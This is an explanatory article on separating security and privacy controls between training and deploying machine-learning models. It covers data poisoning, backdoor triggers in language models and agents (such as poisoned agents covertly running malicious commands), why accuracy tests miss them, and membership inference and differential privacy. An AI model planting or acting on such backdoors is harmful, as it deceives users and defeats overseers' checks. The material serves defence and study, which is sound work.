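# Separate security and privacy controls for training and running machine-learning models

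## What changes when a model moves from training to production

A machine-learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples. In the training phase, also called development, an organisation collects and prepares data, fits the model to it and tests the result. In the production phase, also called deployment, serving or inference, the released model answers live inputs from customers, staff or other programs. The two phases involve different data and expose it to different people, so a safeguard that works well in one may do nothing in the other.

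A control is a technical or organisational measure that lowers a security or privacy risk, such as encryption or a rule that two people must approve a change. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022), the international catalogue of controls better known as ISO/IEC 27002, defines a control slightly more broadly, as a measure that "modifies or maintains risk". This definition includes written policies, which only maintain risk by themselves, although compliance with them can modify it. Controls operate within an environment, which is a set of computers, networks, accounts and data stores that an organisation runs under one set of rules. Access rights in both phases should follow least privilege, which means that each person or program gets only the access its task requires.

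### One model, from raw records to live answers

A bank that wants to catch fraudulent card payments, for example, starts with several years of raw payment records. Each record lists an amount, a time, a shop and an account, and the bank also has the complaints that later showed which payments were fraudulent. Data engineers clean the records, label each payment as fraud or legitimate, and set some aside for testing. The prepared data are nearly as sensitive as the raw records.

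Training turns the prepared data into weights, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour. A training algorithm adjusts the weights to minimise a loss function, which measures how far the model's predictions fall from the correct labels. Write x for the details of a payment, y for its label, w for the weights and f(x, w) for the prediction. With n labelled payments, the algorithm looks for the w that minimises

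(1/n) × Σ loss(f(xᵢ, w), yᵢ).

Every labelled payment enters that sum, so any of them can leave a trace in w. After release, the bank holds w fixed and feeds in new payments whose y nobody knows yet. Tampering with the training data therefore changes w and the answers that all later customers receive, while tampering with a live input changes x and usually affects only the answer to that input.

Before release, engineers test the model on the payments they set aside. The model must pass a release gate, which is the set of checks and approvals required before it may run in production. Engineers then copy the weights into the production environment, along with the code and settings needed to run the model. There, a serving program receives each payment, returns a score and writes a log.

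Large language models, which generate text, go through more stages. A developer first trains the model on huge amounts of internet text, then fine-tunes it on a smaller set of model answers and human preferences, and other companies often adapt it again. Many organisations therefore do only part of the training, or none of it. OWASP AI Exchange's *0. AI Security Overview*, part of an open guide by security practitioners, distinguishes three arrangements. A firm that uses a supplier's hosted model still has to secure its own application, prompts, retrieved documents, accounts and monitoring. If it runs an outside model on its own machines, it also has to protect the integrity of the model files and secure the servers. A firm that trains or adapts a model is also responsible for the training data, the training pipeline and the decision to release the model. One product can mix all three arrangements,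 so OWASP AI Exchange recommends recording who is responsible for each component.

The table lists the bank's assets in both training and production. The consequences it lists are based largely on the OWASP AI Exchange threat matrix, which sorts threats by the asset they harm and where the attack occurs.

| Asset | Phase | Who can reach it | If it leaks | If someone alters it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
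| Raw records | Training | Data engineers; outside data suppliers | Exposes customers' payments | Carries errors or planted records into everything made from them |
| Prepared data | Training | Data and training engineers; the training program | Exposes the same customers, in a form that is easier to search | Changes what the model learns; a doctored test set hides the change |
| Code and settings | Both | Engineers; outside software libraries while they run | Reveals trade secrets | Changes the model or its answers without touching the data |
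| Weights | Made in training, copied to production | Training engineers; release staff; the serving program | Gives rivals the model, and attackers a copy to practise on | Changes the answers that every user gets |
| Live inputs | Production | Users; the serving program; operators; any hosting provider | Exposes current customers | Produces a wrong answer, possibly one the attacker chose |
| Outputs | Production | Users; programs that act on the answers | Can reveal inputs or training data | Misleads whoever relies on them; can carry hostile code into other software |
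| Logs | Both | Operators; security staff; some suppliers | Exposes the inputs and outputs they record | Hides an attack; spoils later training if the bank reuses them |

An asset's value can change when a model moves from training to production. ISO/IEC 27002 gives the example of a company's accounts, whose disclosure stops mattering once the company has published them, though their integrity remains critical. Similarly, if a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, nobody needs to steal them, but an altered copy can still harm the people who run it.

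### Attacks in training and attacks in deployment

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides attacks by the stage at which they occur. In training-stage attacks, called poisoning attacks, the attacker corrupts the data, labels, code or weights. Deployment-stage attacks target a finished model. They include evasion, in which the attacker makes small changes to an input so that the model misjudges it, and privacy attacks, which extract information about the training data or the model.

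The taxonomy also classifies attackers by what they can control. It lists six capabilities for predictive models, such as the bank's, and four for generative models, which produce text, images or other content.

| Capability | Type of model | Where the attacker acts | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of training data | Both | Training | Data poisoning, including backdoors |
| Control of labels, or the lack of it | Predictive | Training | Decides which kinds of poisoning are open to the attacker |
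| Control of source code | Predictive | Training, often through outside libraries | Backdoors and other poisoning |
| Control of the model | Both | Training; the supply chain; fine-tuning services or published weights | Model poisoning; removal of safety behaviour |
| Control of test inputs | Predictive | Production | Evasion; setting off a backdoor |
| Control of outside resources | Generative | Production | Instructions hidden in documents or web pages that the model reads |
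| Query access | Both | Production | Model extraction (copying a model by querying it), privacy attacks, prompt injection (input text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions) |

Two of these names can mislead. NIST uses "testing data" to mean the inputs a model receives after deployment, whereas a data scientist would take it to mean the records set aside for testing before release. NIST's "label limit" is a restriction on the attacker, who in some poisoning attacks cannot choose the labels.

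Query access takes the least effort to get, because attackers use the same interface as everyone else. Vassilev and colleagues therefore call attacks that need little or no inside knowledge the most practical. Anyone who may use a model in production is a potential attacker, while the potential attackers during training are a smaller, more unusual group of insiders, data suppliers, software library developers and, for models trained on internet text, anyone who can publish a web page.

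An attack at one stage can cause damage at another. Poisoned training data can make a model useless, but users typically notice only after deployment. Sensitive records held in the training environment can also leak through the model in production. An attacker who can query the model may be able to work out whether a given person's record was in the training data, an attack known as membership inference. Vassilev and colleagues point out that this danger remains even when cryptography has kept the data confidential throughout training. A bank could fully secure its payment records and still release some of their content in the model's weights.

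Backdoors are hard to handle when security work is divided by phase. A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and that appears only when an input contains a chosen trigger. Suppose a fraudster adds payments for one exact, unusual amount to the bank's training data, all labelled "legitimate". After release, the model scores the fraudster's payments for that amount as safe. Vassilev and colleagues describe backdoor attacks as the only ones in the literature that require control of both training data and live inputs, although an attacker who controls the source code can plant the backdoor that way instead. Reaching the training data requires a break-in, an insider or a careless supplier, while sending the trigger requires only a bank card. Production staff see an ordinary payment and cannot know which amount is the trigger. Most of the defence therefore has to happen before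 release, even though the harm appears afterwards, in logs that a different team may be reading.

OWASP AI Exchange describes another way an attack can move from development to production. An attacker breaks into the development environment, steals the model, tests manipulated inputs on the copy until one works, and then sends that input to the deployed system. The bank's query limits and alarms for suspicious use don't affect the testing, because it happens on the attacker's own machine. This does not contradict the claim about backdoors, since the attacker never alters the training data. But a security team that monitors only production would see only the final input arrive.

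Vassilev and colleagues also deliberately limit NIST's division to attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning, leaving ordinary computer break-ins to existing taxonomies. OWASP AI Exchange gives break-ins a separate category. Besides development-time threats and threats through use of the model, it lists runtime threats such as the theft of live inputs from a server. The OWASP scheme is more useful for planning controls, because a production environment has to withstand both attacks made by querying the model and break-ins to the machine it runs on.

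### Real data in the development environment

Ordinary software teams usually keep real data only in production. A programmer can test a payments app with invented customers because the app's logic does not depend on who the customers are. *Separate Production and Development Environments (SS-08-031)*, a standard from the Georgia Technology Authority, the US state's technology agency, sets out typical rules. Production must be physically or logically separate from development and testing, and the two sides must use different passwords. Developers may enter production only to troubleshoot, if at all, and all their activity there must be recorded. The stated reason is the risk of accidental or unauthorized changes to the live system.

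A fraud-detection model trained on invented payments learns what their inventor thinks fraud looks like. OWASP AI Exchange's *3. Development-time threats* begins its list of differences between AI development and other software work with engineers' need for real, typically sensitive data to train a model, which means an organisation must extend data protection from the live system to the development environment.

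This complicates control 8.31 of ISO/IEC 27002, under which organisations should separate and secure their development, test and production environments. *ISO 27001:2022 Annex A 8.31 Separation of Development, Test and Production Environments*, a guide from the vendor High Table, says the control is meant to protect production and its data from development and test activities, so the protection runs in one direction. *Ensuring Secure Separation of Development, Test, and Production Environments*, a page from another vendor, ISMS.online, paraphrases the detailed guidance as saying that organisations should not move sensitive information into development or testing unless those environments have equivalent security measures, and that nobody should be able to change both development and production without prior approval. ISMS.online used AI to produce the page, so the gist deserves more trust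 than the wording.

Half of control 8.31 still applies unchanged to machine learning, since the bank still needs to stop a data scientist from changing the live fraud model on a whim. The other half needs rethinking. It treats real records in development as an exception that requires equivalent security, but the bank uses real records there every time it trains a model, so that security has to be permanent. OWASP AI Exchange says the control only partly covers the need and recommends further separation within development. It suggests separate areas for application developers, data engineering, training, data from outside suppliers and data collected in operation. Access can then differ by job. For example, an application developer may need to read some training records but have no reason to change them.

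ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, requires developers to create dedicated environments for development and model tuning, with technical controls that enforce separation and least privilege. It allows training data from non-public sources only in the training and development environments, which keeps that data out of production. Georgia's rule, by contrast, bars developers from production. ETSI's wording comes from the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), a voluntary code published a little over ten months before ETSI adopted the standard.

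Machine learning puts real data in both development and production, so OWASP AI Exchange goes too far when it says that development typically holds the sensitive data "instead of the production environment". The bank's live payments are as private as last year's, and the OWASP matrix itself lists the leak of live inputs as a production threat. Some training data also come from production, as when an organisation continuously trains a model on what its users send. Many language-model systems also have a retrieval store, a collection of documents that the deployed model searches and reads when it answers. OWASP AI Exchange argues that these documents affect the model's behaviour much as training data do and need the same controls, but they have to be in production for the model to use them.

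Read literally, the ETSI rule would forbid a bank from training on live payments, since a payment would become training data while still in production. ETSI is very unlikely to have meant this, because the same standard also requires developers to repeat their data checks when they revise a model through continuous learning. A workable reading is that the bank may collect payment records in production but should assemble and keep the training set elsewhere.

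ISO/IEC 27090, published on 14 October 2026, covers security threats specific to AI systems throughout their life cycle (ISO/IEC, 2026). OWASP AI Exchange contributed 70 pages to the work on the standard.

### Separate environments, controls and legal purposes

People use "separation" for several arrangements, and having one does not guarantee the others. For example, a bank can run training and production in separate environments, each with its own network, accounts and storage, and still let the same forty employees read everything in both.

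Separating controls means deciding which measures apply to each asset. A query limit protects a model that customers can reach, but not a database of old payments. Checking for planted records helps before training, but it cannot stop a customer from later sending the model a manipulated input. Different controls can also be applied within one environment, which matters to small organisations that cannot afford two. For ordinary software, the Georgia standard allows this where physical separation is not feasible, provided the security measures are at least as strong.

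Separate legal purposes concern why an organisation uses personal data. A bank receives payment details to process payments, and training a fraud model on them is a further use that needs its own justification. A secure training environment does not provide that justification. The UK government reminds developers that data-protection duties can also apply to pseudonymised data, such as records in which codes replace names. Conversely, a bank with a sound legal basis for training may still keep the records where employees who don't need them can open them. ETSI connects the technical and legal sides by requiring system operators to tell users where and how their data will be used, including whether it will be used to retrain the model.

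## Protecting training data and code from tampering

Anyone who can add or alter records in the bank's training data can change its fraud model without directly editing the trained weights. The safeguards that work against such data poisoning depend largely on what the attacker wants the model to do.

### How altered data become altered behaviour

A training program reaches its weights in many small steps. At each step it takes a batch of b records, calculates how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and moves every weight in the direction that lowers the loss:

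w ← w − (η/b) × Σ ∇loss(f(xᵢ, w), yᵢ).

Here η is the step size, and ∇loss is the list of slopes, one for each weight. The sum includes false records in the same way as true ones.

The crudest attack degrades the whole model, for example by scrambling labels at random. True records counteract the effect of false ones on the weights, so the damage depends on the false records' share of the data. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted a known share ε of the text used to train language models and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The damage roughly followed C × ε^a, where C and a varied with the model's size and the length of training. They proved that a smooth model at its optimum would generally give a = 2, so that halving the share would cut the damage to a quarter, but the exponents they measured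 were not whole numbers. An ordinary accuracy test can reveal this kind of attack.

Other attackers want the model to misjudge only chosen cases, such as payments to one shop or questions about one company. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted text that favoured one name in a pair, such as Boeing over Airbus. When this text made up 0.1% of the training data, a model with 1.3 billion parameters (weights) preferred the favoured name in 71.5% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model. The attack needs no trigger, and tests that don't cover the chosen subject will not detect it.

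A backdoor does need a trigger, such as the unusual amount in the payments that the fraudster planted as "legitimate". Let t be 1 for a payment of that amount and 0 for any other. In a simple model that adds up weighted features to get a fraud score, the slope of the loss for the weight on t is the prediction error multiplied by t. Honest payments have t = 0, so they never move that weight, while each planted payment lowers it a little. After one pass through data with m planted payments, the weight has moved by about

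m × (η/b) × (average error on the planted payments).

The total number of payments, n, does not appear in the result. The calculation is a simplification because a neural network has no separate weight for each feature, but it shows how a backdoor can survive the addition of more honest data.

### Why accuracy tests miss a backdoor

Suppose one genuine payment in a million is for the fraudster's amount, and the bank tests its model on 100,000 payments. The chance that none of them contains the trigger is (1 − 0.000001)^100,000, or about 90%. If one does, a wrong answer on it lowers the measured accuracy by 0.001 percentage points.

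Language models with backdoors can score about as well as clean models on ordinary tests. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a backdoor in models that run commands on a user's computer. After the first stage of training, their poisoned models with 4 billion parameters averaged 58.5% on five standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, used fine-tuning to plant a backdoor in a similar agent. It chose the right command for 88.0% of ordinary requests, compared with 87.7% for a clean agent trained the same way. When the trigger was present, the poisoned agent also carried out a hidden malicious action 99.6% of the time.

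Testers could look for triggers directly, but they would have to guess what they are. Hu and colleagues got their strongest results with text that occurs naturally in file paths, which no tester would suspect.

### The 250-document study

In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published the best-known measurement of how much poisoned data it takes to create a backdoor, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. The standard amount of training text was about 20 tokens (words or word fragments) per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They also trained the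 two smaller sizes on half and double the standard amount of text. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times, producing 72 models.

Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and several hundred random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. To test whether it worked, the researchers gave each model 300 clean excerpts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of its output, a number that rises as text becomes less predictable. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

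With 100 poisoned documents, the attack failed at every model size, but with 250 it raised perplexity by more than 200 at every size by the end of training. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest model, but this did not protect it. In fine-tuning, the attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of harmless examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

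A poisoned document averages 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the smallest model's 12 billion training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's 260 billion. The last column of the table shows how many such documents would fit within a limit of 0.001% suspect text.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken by 250 documents | Documents allowed by a 0.001% limit |
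|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 71 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.00105% | 238 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 833 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 1,548 |

A limit on the share of poisoned documents that would have protected the smallest model would have let in six times as much poison as was needed to attack the largest. A developer could tighten the limit for each bigger model, but measuring the poisoned share requires already knowing which documents are poisoned, and a developer who knew that could delete them.

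The study has limits. Gibberish is a simple and fairly harmless behaviour to teach, and 13 billion parameters is small for a commercial language model. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives the fine-tuning developers normally do before release, although in a separate experiment, more training on clean text slowly weakened a different backdoor. They also put the poison directly into the training data. Anthropic argues that getting text into the data was always the attacker's main difficulty, since an attacker who could guarantee that one web page was included could just make that page longer.

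### Count, share and dilution in later experiments

A 2026 study by Pallakonda and colleagues supports part of the count rule but shows that 250 poisoned examples are not always enough. They ran 161 fine-tuning runs on one model, varying the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data, but no run with fewer than 750 produced a backdoor. Clean examples helped hide the attack. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the agents usually misbehaved on ordinary requests too, where a tester could notice.

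The 2025 study left open whether a harmful backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives later training on clean data. Hu and colleagues tested this and found that it did. With poison in 0.1% of a 100-billion-token dataset, the finished 4-billion-parameter agent ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts containing an ordinary-text trigger. A 600-million-parameter model was less vulnerable, at 13.1%. A rare string of symbols was a much weaker trigger, with a rate of 10.5% for the larger model. When the researchers cut the poison for that trigger to about 500,000 tokens in 2,500 documents, the attack succeeded on only 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. That is slightly more poisoned text than the 2025 study needed to produce gibberish reliably. A complex action that has to survive fine-tuning seems to need far more poison than a simple one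 measured straight away.

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) directly disputes the count rule. Its attack uses innocent-looking fine-tuning data to slant a model's opinions, and the attack's success tracked the percentage of poisoned data rather than the number of poisoned examples. Both findings can be right, because an attack that gradually slants general answers is closer to the chosen-case attacks than to one that relies on a rare trigger.

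In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) show that adding clean data can make a backdoor work when the poisoned examples alone do not. They fine-tuned a model on 5,000 lists of numbers written by a copy of that model under instructions to answer in German. Every prompt contained the name Michael, which served as the trigger, and no list contained any German. The fine-tuned model never answered in German. After they added 100,000 similar lists made without the instruction or the name, the model answered in German to 72.0% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Clarke and colleagues suggest that training on poisoned examples alone cannot separate the effect of the trigger from the effect of the task, because the two always occur together, and that clean examples of the same task supply the missing contrast.

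In that experiment, the poisoned share fell from 100% to under 5% while the attack grew stronger, so a threshold based on that percentage would have wrongly indicated an improvement. The result also undermines the safety check of fine-tuning a model on a suspect batch alone to see whether anything goes wrong.

### Controls from collection to the training run

**Trusted sources.** Developers first decide whose data to accept. A bank can take records only from its own systems and named suppliers, which shuts out strangers who plant text on the web. Developers of large language models have less choice. According to Graf and colleagues, the public web archive Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents available in Dolma 3, a large open training dataset. They estimated how often a planted web comment would reach such a dataset by multiplying three rates: 3.4% of sampled pages carried comments,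 71.9% of simulated planted comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those passed the filters. The result is 0.13%, so an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the dataset would have to try roughly 190,000 pages.

Even a reputable source can be tampered with if outsiders can edit it. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. The bank's own records are not entirely safe either, because some of the customers who create them are fraudsters.

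Recording a hash of each file when a dataset is collected lets users detect later changes. A hash is a short string that a program calculates from a file, and any change to the file produces a different string. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues showed why this matters when they examined large image datasets published as lists of web links. Everyone who used such a list downloaded the images again, sometimes years later. By then some domain names had expired, and a new owner could serve different images from the same addresses. Inspecting the list on the day it was published would not have revealed the problem. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recounts that, for about $60, an attacker could have bought enough expired domains to poison 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which is 40,000 images in a list of 400 million.

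If the makers of a dataset of links record a hash of each image when they list it, later users can reject any file that doesn't match. The same check catches changes to the bank's records in storage or transit, as long as the attacker can't also change the hashes. It doesn't detect content that was already poisoned when it was collected. It also rejects images with harmless changes, such as those a website has compressed again, so a dataset of links shrinks over time unless its makers keep copies.

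**Provenance records.** Provenance is a verifiable record of where data came from and what people or programs did to them. For each batch, the bank would record the source, the date, the responsible account, every cleaning step and the models trained on it. The bank could then spot batches with no recorded origin and, after a supplier reported a break-in, find every affected model. Provenance can also reveal poisoned data that hashes cannot trace. Zhang and colleagues studied Poison Fountain, a service that feeds deliberately faulty text and code to the programs that collect web pages for AI training. Because the service generates new content for every request, a list of known bad hashes never matches, and the researchers had to trace it through records of which addresses Common Crawl had visited. Provenance cannot show whether a correctly recorded source was honest.

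Filters remove documents that look damaged, repetitive or unusual, and they work best against crude poisoning. Zhang and colleagues ran poisoned code from Poison Fountain through the public filters used for StarCoder2, a code-writing model. The filters passed 93.6% of the poisoned files, compared with 95.0% of unfiltered code from GitHub, because they check the form of code and the poisoned code was well formed. People who checked a sample of the poisoned files by hand found errors in 66.5% of them. Six language models asked to find the errors did not agree closely with the human checkers.

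The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) similarly describes existing defences as largely ineffective against poisoned data that looks statistically normal. Draganov and colleagues tested 11 defences that work on the data, including having another model rewrite every answer, and none reliably stopped their attack.

Better filters do make poisoning harder. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter for paired images and text that caught 98.44% of poisoned examples on average and wrongly removed 5.38% of clean ones. If a text filter performed equally well, an attacker would have to plant about 16,000 documents for 250 to survive. That would be difficult for an attacker who controls only a few web pages, but an automated posting tool would make it much easier.

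**Restricted write access.** Since few people need to change training data, the bank can reserve write access for a workload identity (an account that belongs to a program, not a person) and require a second person to approve any manual correction. Labels need the same protection as records, because changing a payment's label from "fraud" to "legitimate" is enough to poison the record. These rules stop a curious employee or a thief with an analyst's password from editing data after collection, but they don't stop poisoned data that arrives through the approved route or tampering by someone whose job is to write the data. Souly and colleagues point out that developers often get fine-tuning examples from outside contractors, and an attacker could become one.

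**Pinned code dependencies.** Training programs rely on outside libraries, and many projects install the newest version automatically. An attacker who takes over a library can then change the training process, or the data as the program loads them, without access to the dataset. Pinning means naming the exact version of each library and its own dependencies, and recording their hashes, so that a new release cannot be installed unnoticed. Pinning does not help if the pinned version was already malicious, and it delays security fixes until somebody reviews and updates the pin.

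A pretrained model downloaded as a starting point needs pinning too. But pinning wouldn't stop the attack that Pallakonda and colleagues studied, because the attacker is the model's publisher. A matching hash, or even a valid signature on the finished model, would show only that the buyer had received the publisher's poisoned file.

A training run is reproducible if another team can repeat it from the recorded data, code, settings and random seed (the number that fixes the program's random choices) and get the same model. If the models differ, somebody may have altered the weights or used data missing from the record. However, large runs on many processors rarely match exactly, because small differences in the order of calculations build up. The comparison may therefore have to allow some tolerance, and a subtle change could go undetected.

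Every repeat of a training run on the recorded data includes any poison in that data. Changing the seed does not reliably reveal the poison, since Pallakonda and colleagues found that near the threshold for a backdoor to take hold, the seed alone could determine whether it did. In four runs that differed only in the seed, the attack's success ranged from 23% to 99.7%, while the final training losses were within 0.007 of each other. A clean result from one repeat therefore does not show that the data is free of poison, and an alarm based only on training loss would have missed the difference.

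### Repairing a poisoned model

Once a poisoned model is in production, the quickest response is to filter its inputs or outputs. *BhashaGuard* (2026), a paper on poisoning defences for Hindi language models, notes that such filters leave the model's parameters unchanged. The backdoor remains, and the filter has to detect it each time it is used. At the bank, an input filter would need to be given the trigger amount, and an output filter would receive only a low fraud score, like that of most honest payments.

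Filters work better when the output is recognisably harmful on its own. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that checks each command before an agent runs it. They tested it with only one malicious command, repeated many times. The monitor caught every instance and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate commands, but the test does not show how well it would catch other malicious commands. Such a monitor can limit the harm from a poisoned agent while the owner prepares a replacement.

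Engineers can also try to repair the weights. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that removes the parts of a network that stay inactive on clean inputs and then fine-tunes the rest. Repair can make a healthy model worse. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) applied eight repair methods to image classifiers whose training data contained practically no poison. Seven methods reduced accuracy by between 0.13 and 5.70 percentage points, and the eighth ruined the models. A bank that repairs a model on suspicion may therefore lose accuracy for no benefit, and it cannot confirm that a backdoor is gone unless it knows the trigger. Further training on clean data is no more certain to remove a backdoor, since Hu and colleagues' backdoor survived three stages of it.

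Retraining from scratch removes the backdoor only if the team first removes the poisoned data. For the bank's fraud model, finding the false records will probably cost more than the computing. For a large language model, the computing is also substantial. Graf and colleagues needed about nine hours on four multi-processor machines to train a model with 1.3 billion parameters on roughly 52 billion tokens. Training time on the same machines grows roughly in proportion to parameters multiplied by tokens, so the largest model in the 250-document study would take about 50 times as long, or nearly three weeks.

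Rolling back can take less work. If the poison arrived recently and the bank kept a copy of the previous release, it can put that release back into production within minutes, though the older model will be worse at detecting new kinds of fraud. Returning to an earlier checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights from partway through training, is harder. When 250 poisoned documents lie at random in the data, the first one appears on average after 1/251 of the run, or 0.4%, so going back to a checkpoint from before any poison means repeating almost all of the training. A later checkpoint might do, since 100 documents were too few to create the backdoor in the 2025 study, but choosing one safely requires knowing where the poison was. If the team had trained on each source in a separate, recorded block, it could return to the checkpoint just before the bad block and continue without that block.

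## Limiting what a model can reveal about its training data

Even if nobody has tampered with a training set, a model trained on it can cause harm in production by leaking some of its content. Output filters and query limits make the leak harder to exploit but, as with a backdoor, they don't change the weights, so the main remedies have to be applied before release.

### Memorisation and the attacks that expose it

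A model memorises a training example when its weights hold information specific to that example, beyond the general pattern. The bank's fraud model, for example, will tend to have a slightly lower loss on payments it trained on than on similar payments outside its training data. For language models, *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) describes the same effect as an unusually high probability for a particular sequence of training text. According to *Beyond Disclosure* (2026), a paper on privacy harm in AI systems, models memorise more when they are larger or when their data contain duplicates or rare sequences. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites estimates that language models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences, a range too wide to help judge any one model.

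In the simplest form of membership inference, the attacker measures the model's loss on a record they have and guesses that the record was in the training data if the loss is low. A stronger method first trains many reference models, some with the record and some without, to learn what loss to expect in each case. Membership inference matters most when membership is itself sensitive. Knowing that somebody's payments helped train a general fraud model reveals little more than where they bank, but if the model was trained only on customers in debt, it also reveals that they were in debt.

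The success of a membership inference attack is measured by two rates. The true-positive rate is the share of members (people whose data was used in training) that the attack identifies, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members that it wrongly identifies as members. *Membership Inference Attacks on Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2026) treats the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate as the practical measure. If 1,000 people out of a million are members, a false-positive rate of 1% produces about 10,000 wrong names, compared with at most 1,000 right ones.

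Extraction gives the attacker text they may not already have. Researchers usually test for it by giving the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from its training data and checking whether it produces the other 50 exactly. The bank's fraud model returns only a score, so nobody can prompt it for text. But a customer-service chatbot fine-tuned on old letters could repeat them. In 2021, Carlini and colleagues got the language model GPT-2 to reproduce people's contact details word for word.

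### Collecting less and removing copies

Removing details from the training data prevents the model from memorising them. The bank can drop names, replace account numbers with codes, round times to the hour and delete any field that does not improve fraud detection. Oualha (2025) warns in *SoK*, a survey of privacy technologies, that attackers can still link cleaned records to other datasets. For example, somebody who has seen a customer's receipt may recognise the payment from the shop, hour and amount.

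Free text is harder to clean. De-identification software looks for set categories such as names, addresses and identification numbers, but a letter that mentions a rare illness and a small village may identify its writer without containing a name. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that de-identification reduces leakage from fine-tuned models but does not necessarily end it.

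Removing duplicate records is another measure that takes little effort. Each copy of a record adds its own term to the loss that training minimises, so a record that appears ten times counts ten times. A program that deletes only exact copies will miss copies of a form letter that differ only in the date. Removing duplicates also doesn't protect records that appear only once, such as a customer's only payment to a clinic.

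Repeated passes through the training data have much the same effect as duplicate copies in it. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) measured this using the AUC, the chance that an attack scores a random member of the training data higher than a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Over ten passes, the AUC against a model with 140 million parameters rose from 0.573 to 0.797. In a separate comparison, which used smaller models and held the total amount of training constant, the AUC was 0.744 after two passes over half the data and 0.620 after one pass over all of it.

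### Differentially private training

Cleaning data lowers the risk by an unknown amount. Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on how much one record can change the result of a computation, whatever the record contains. Let M be a training method that makes some random choices, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in that D contains one extra record. The method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models,

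Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ,

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. A smaller ε, known as the privacy budget, means stronger protection. The term δ is a tiny allowance for cases in which the main limit fails.

The limit on membership inference follows directly. Let S be the set of all models that would lead a particular attacker to answer "member". If the record was in the training data, the attacker gives that answer with probability Pr[M(D) ∈ S], which is the true-positive rate. If it was not, the probability is Pr[M(D′) ∈ S], the false-positive rate. Therefore

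true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ.

The table applies this to an attacker who accepts a false-positive rate of 0.1%, ignoring δ.

| ε | Highest possible true-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% |
| 2 | 0.74% |
| 4 | 5.5% |
| 6 | 40% |
| 8 | No limit (the formula gives 298%) |

At ε = 1, even the best possible attack finds fewer than three members in a thousand. This limit has no effect above about ε = 6.9, where e^ε reaches 1,000. Swapping D and D′ gives a second limit, but at ε = 8 it only keeps the true-positive rate below 99.97%. A model trained at ε = 8 may still resist every known attack, but the guarantee provides almost no assurance of that.

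The standard way to get the guarantee is to change the training step. Write gᵢ for the gradient of record i, which is its ∇loss in the ordinary training step. The program first clips any gradient longer than a chosen length C:

gᵢ ← gᵢ × min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖).

It then adds random noise to the sum before moving the weights:

w ← w − (η/b) × (Σ gᵢ + noise).

With clipping, no record can contribute more than C to the sum. The noise has a standard deviation of σ × C, where σ is a multiplier, so it can hide whether any one record was included. The program also picks each batch at random and tracks the total privacy loss across all steps. Before training, engineers choose σ and the number of steps to keep this total within the privacy budget.

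*Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) sets out two properties that matter after release. First, later processing cannot weaken the guarantee unless it uses the private data again. The protection therefore still holds in production, however many queries attackers send and even if they steal the model. It does not cover customers' live inputs, which need separate controls. Second, privacy losses accumulate when an organisation analyses the same data repeatedly, which is called composition. If the bank trained a new model on the same payments every month at ε = 1, simple addition would give ε = 12 after a year. More careful accounting gives a lower total, but it still grows with each new model.

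### What counts as one record

The guarantee depends on the unit by which D and D′ differ. This unit can be one payment, one stretch of text or everything about one person. If a customer made 300 of the payments in the training data, a guarantee of ε = 1 per payment gives only ε = 300 for the customer, which provides no meaningful protection. To protect each customer, the bank would have to group the payments by customer and clip each customer's combined contribution. This requires more noise for the same ε.

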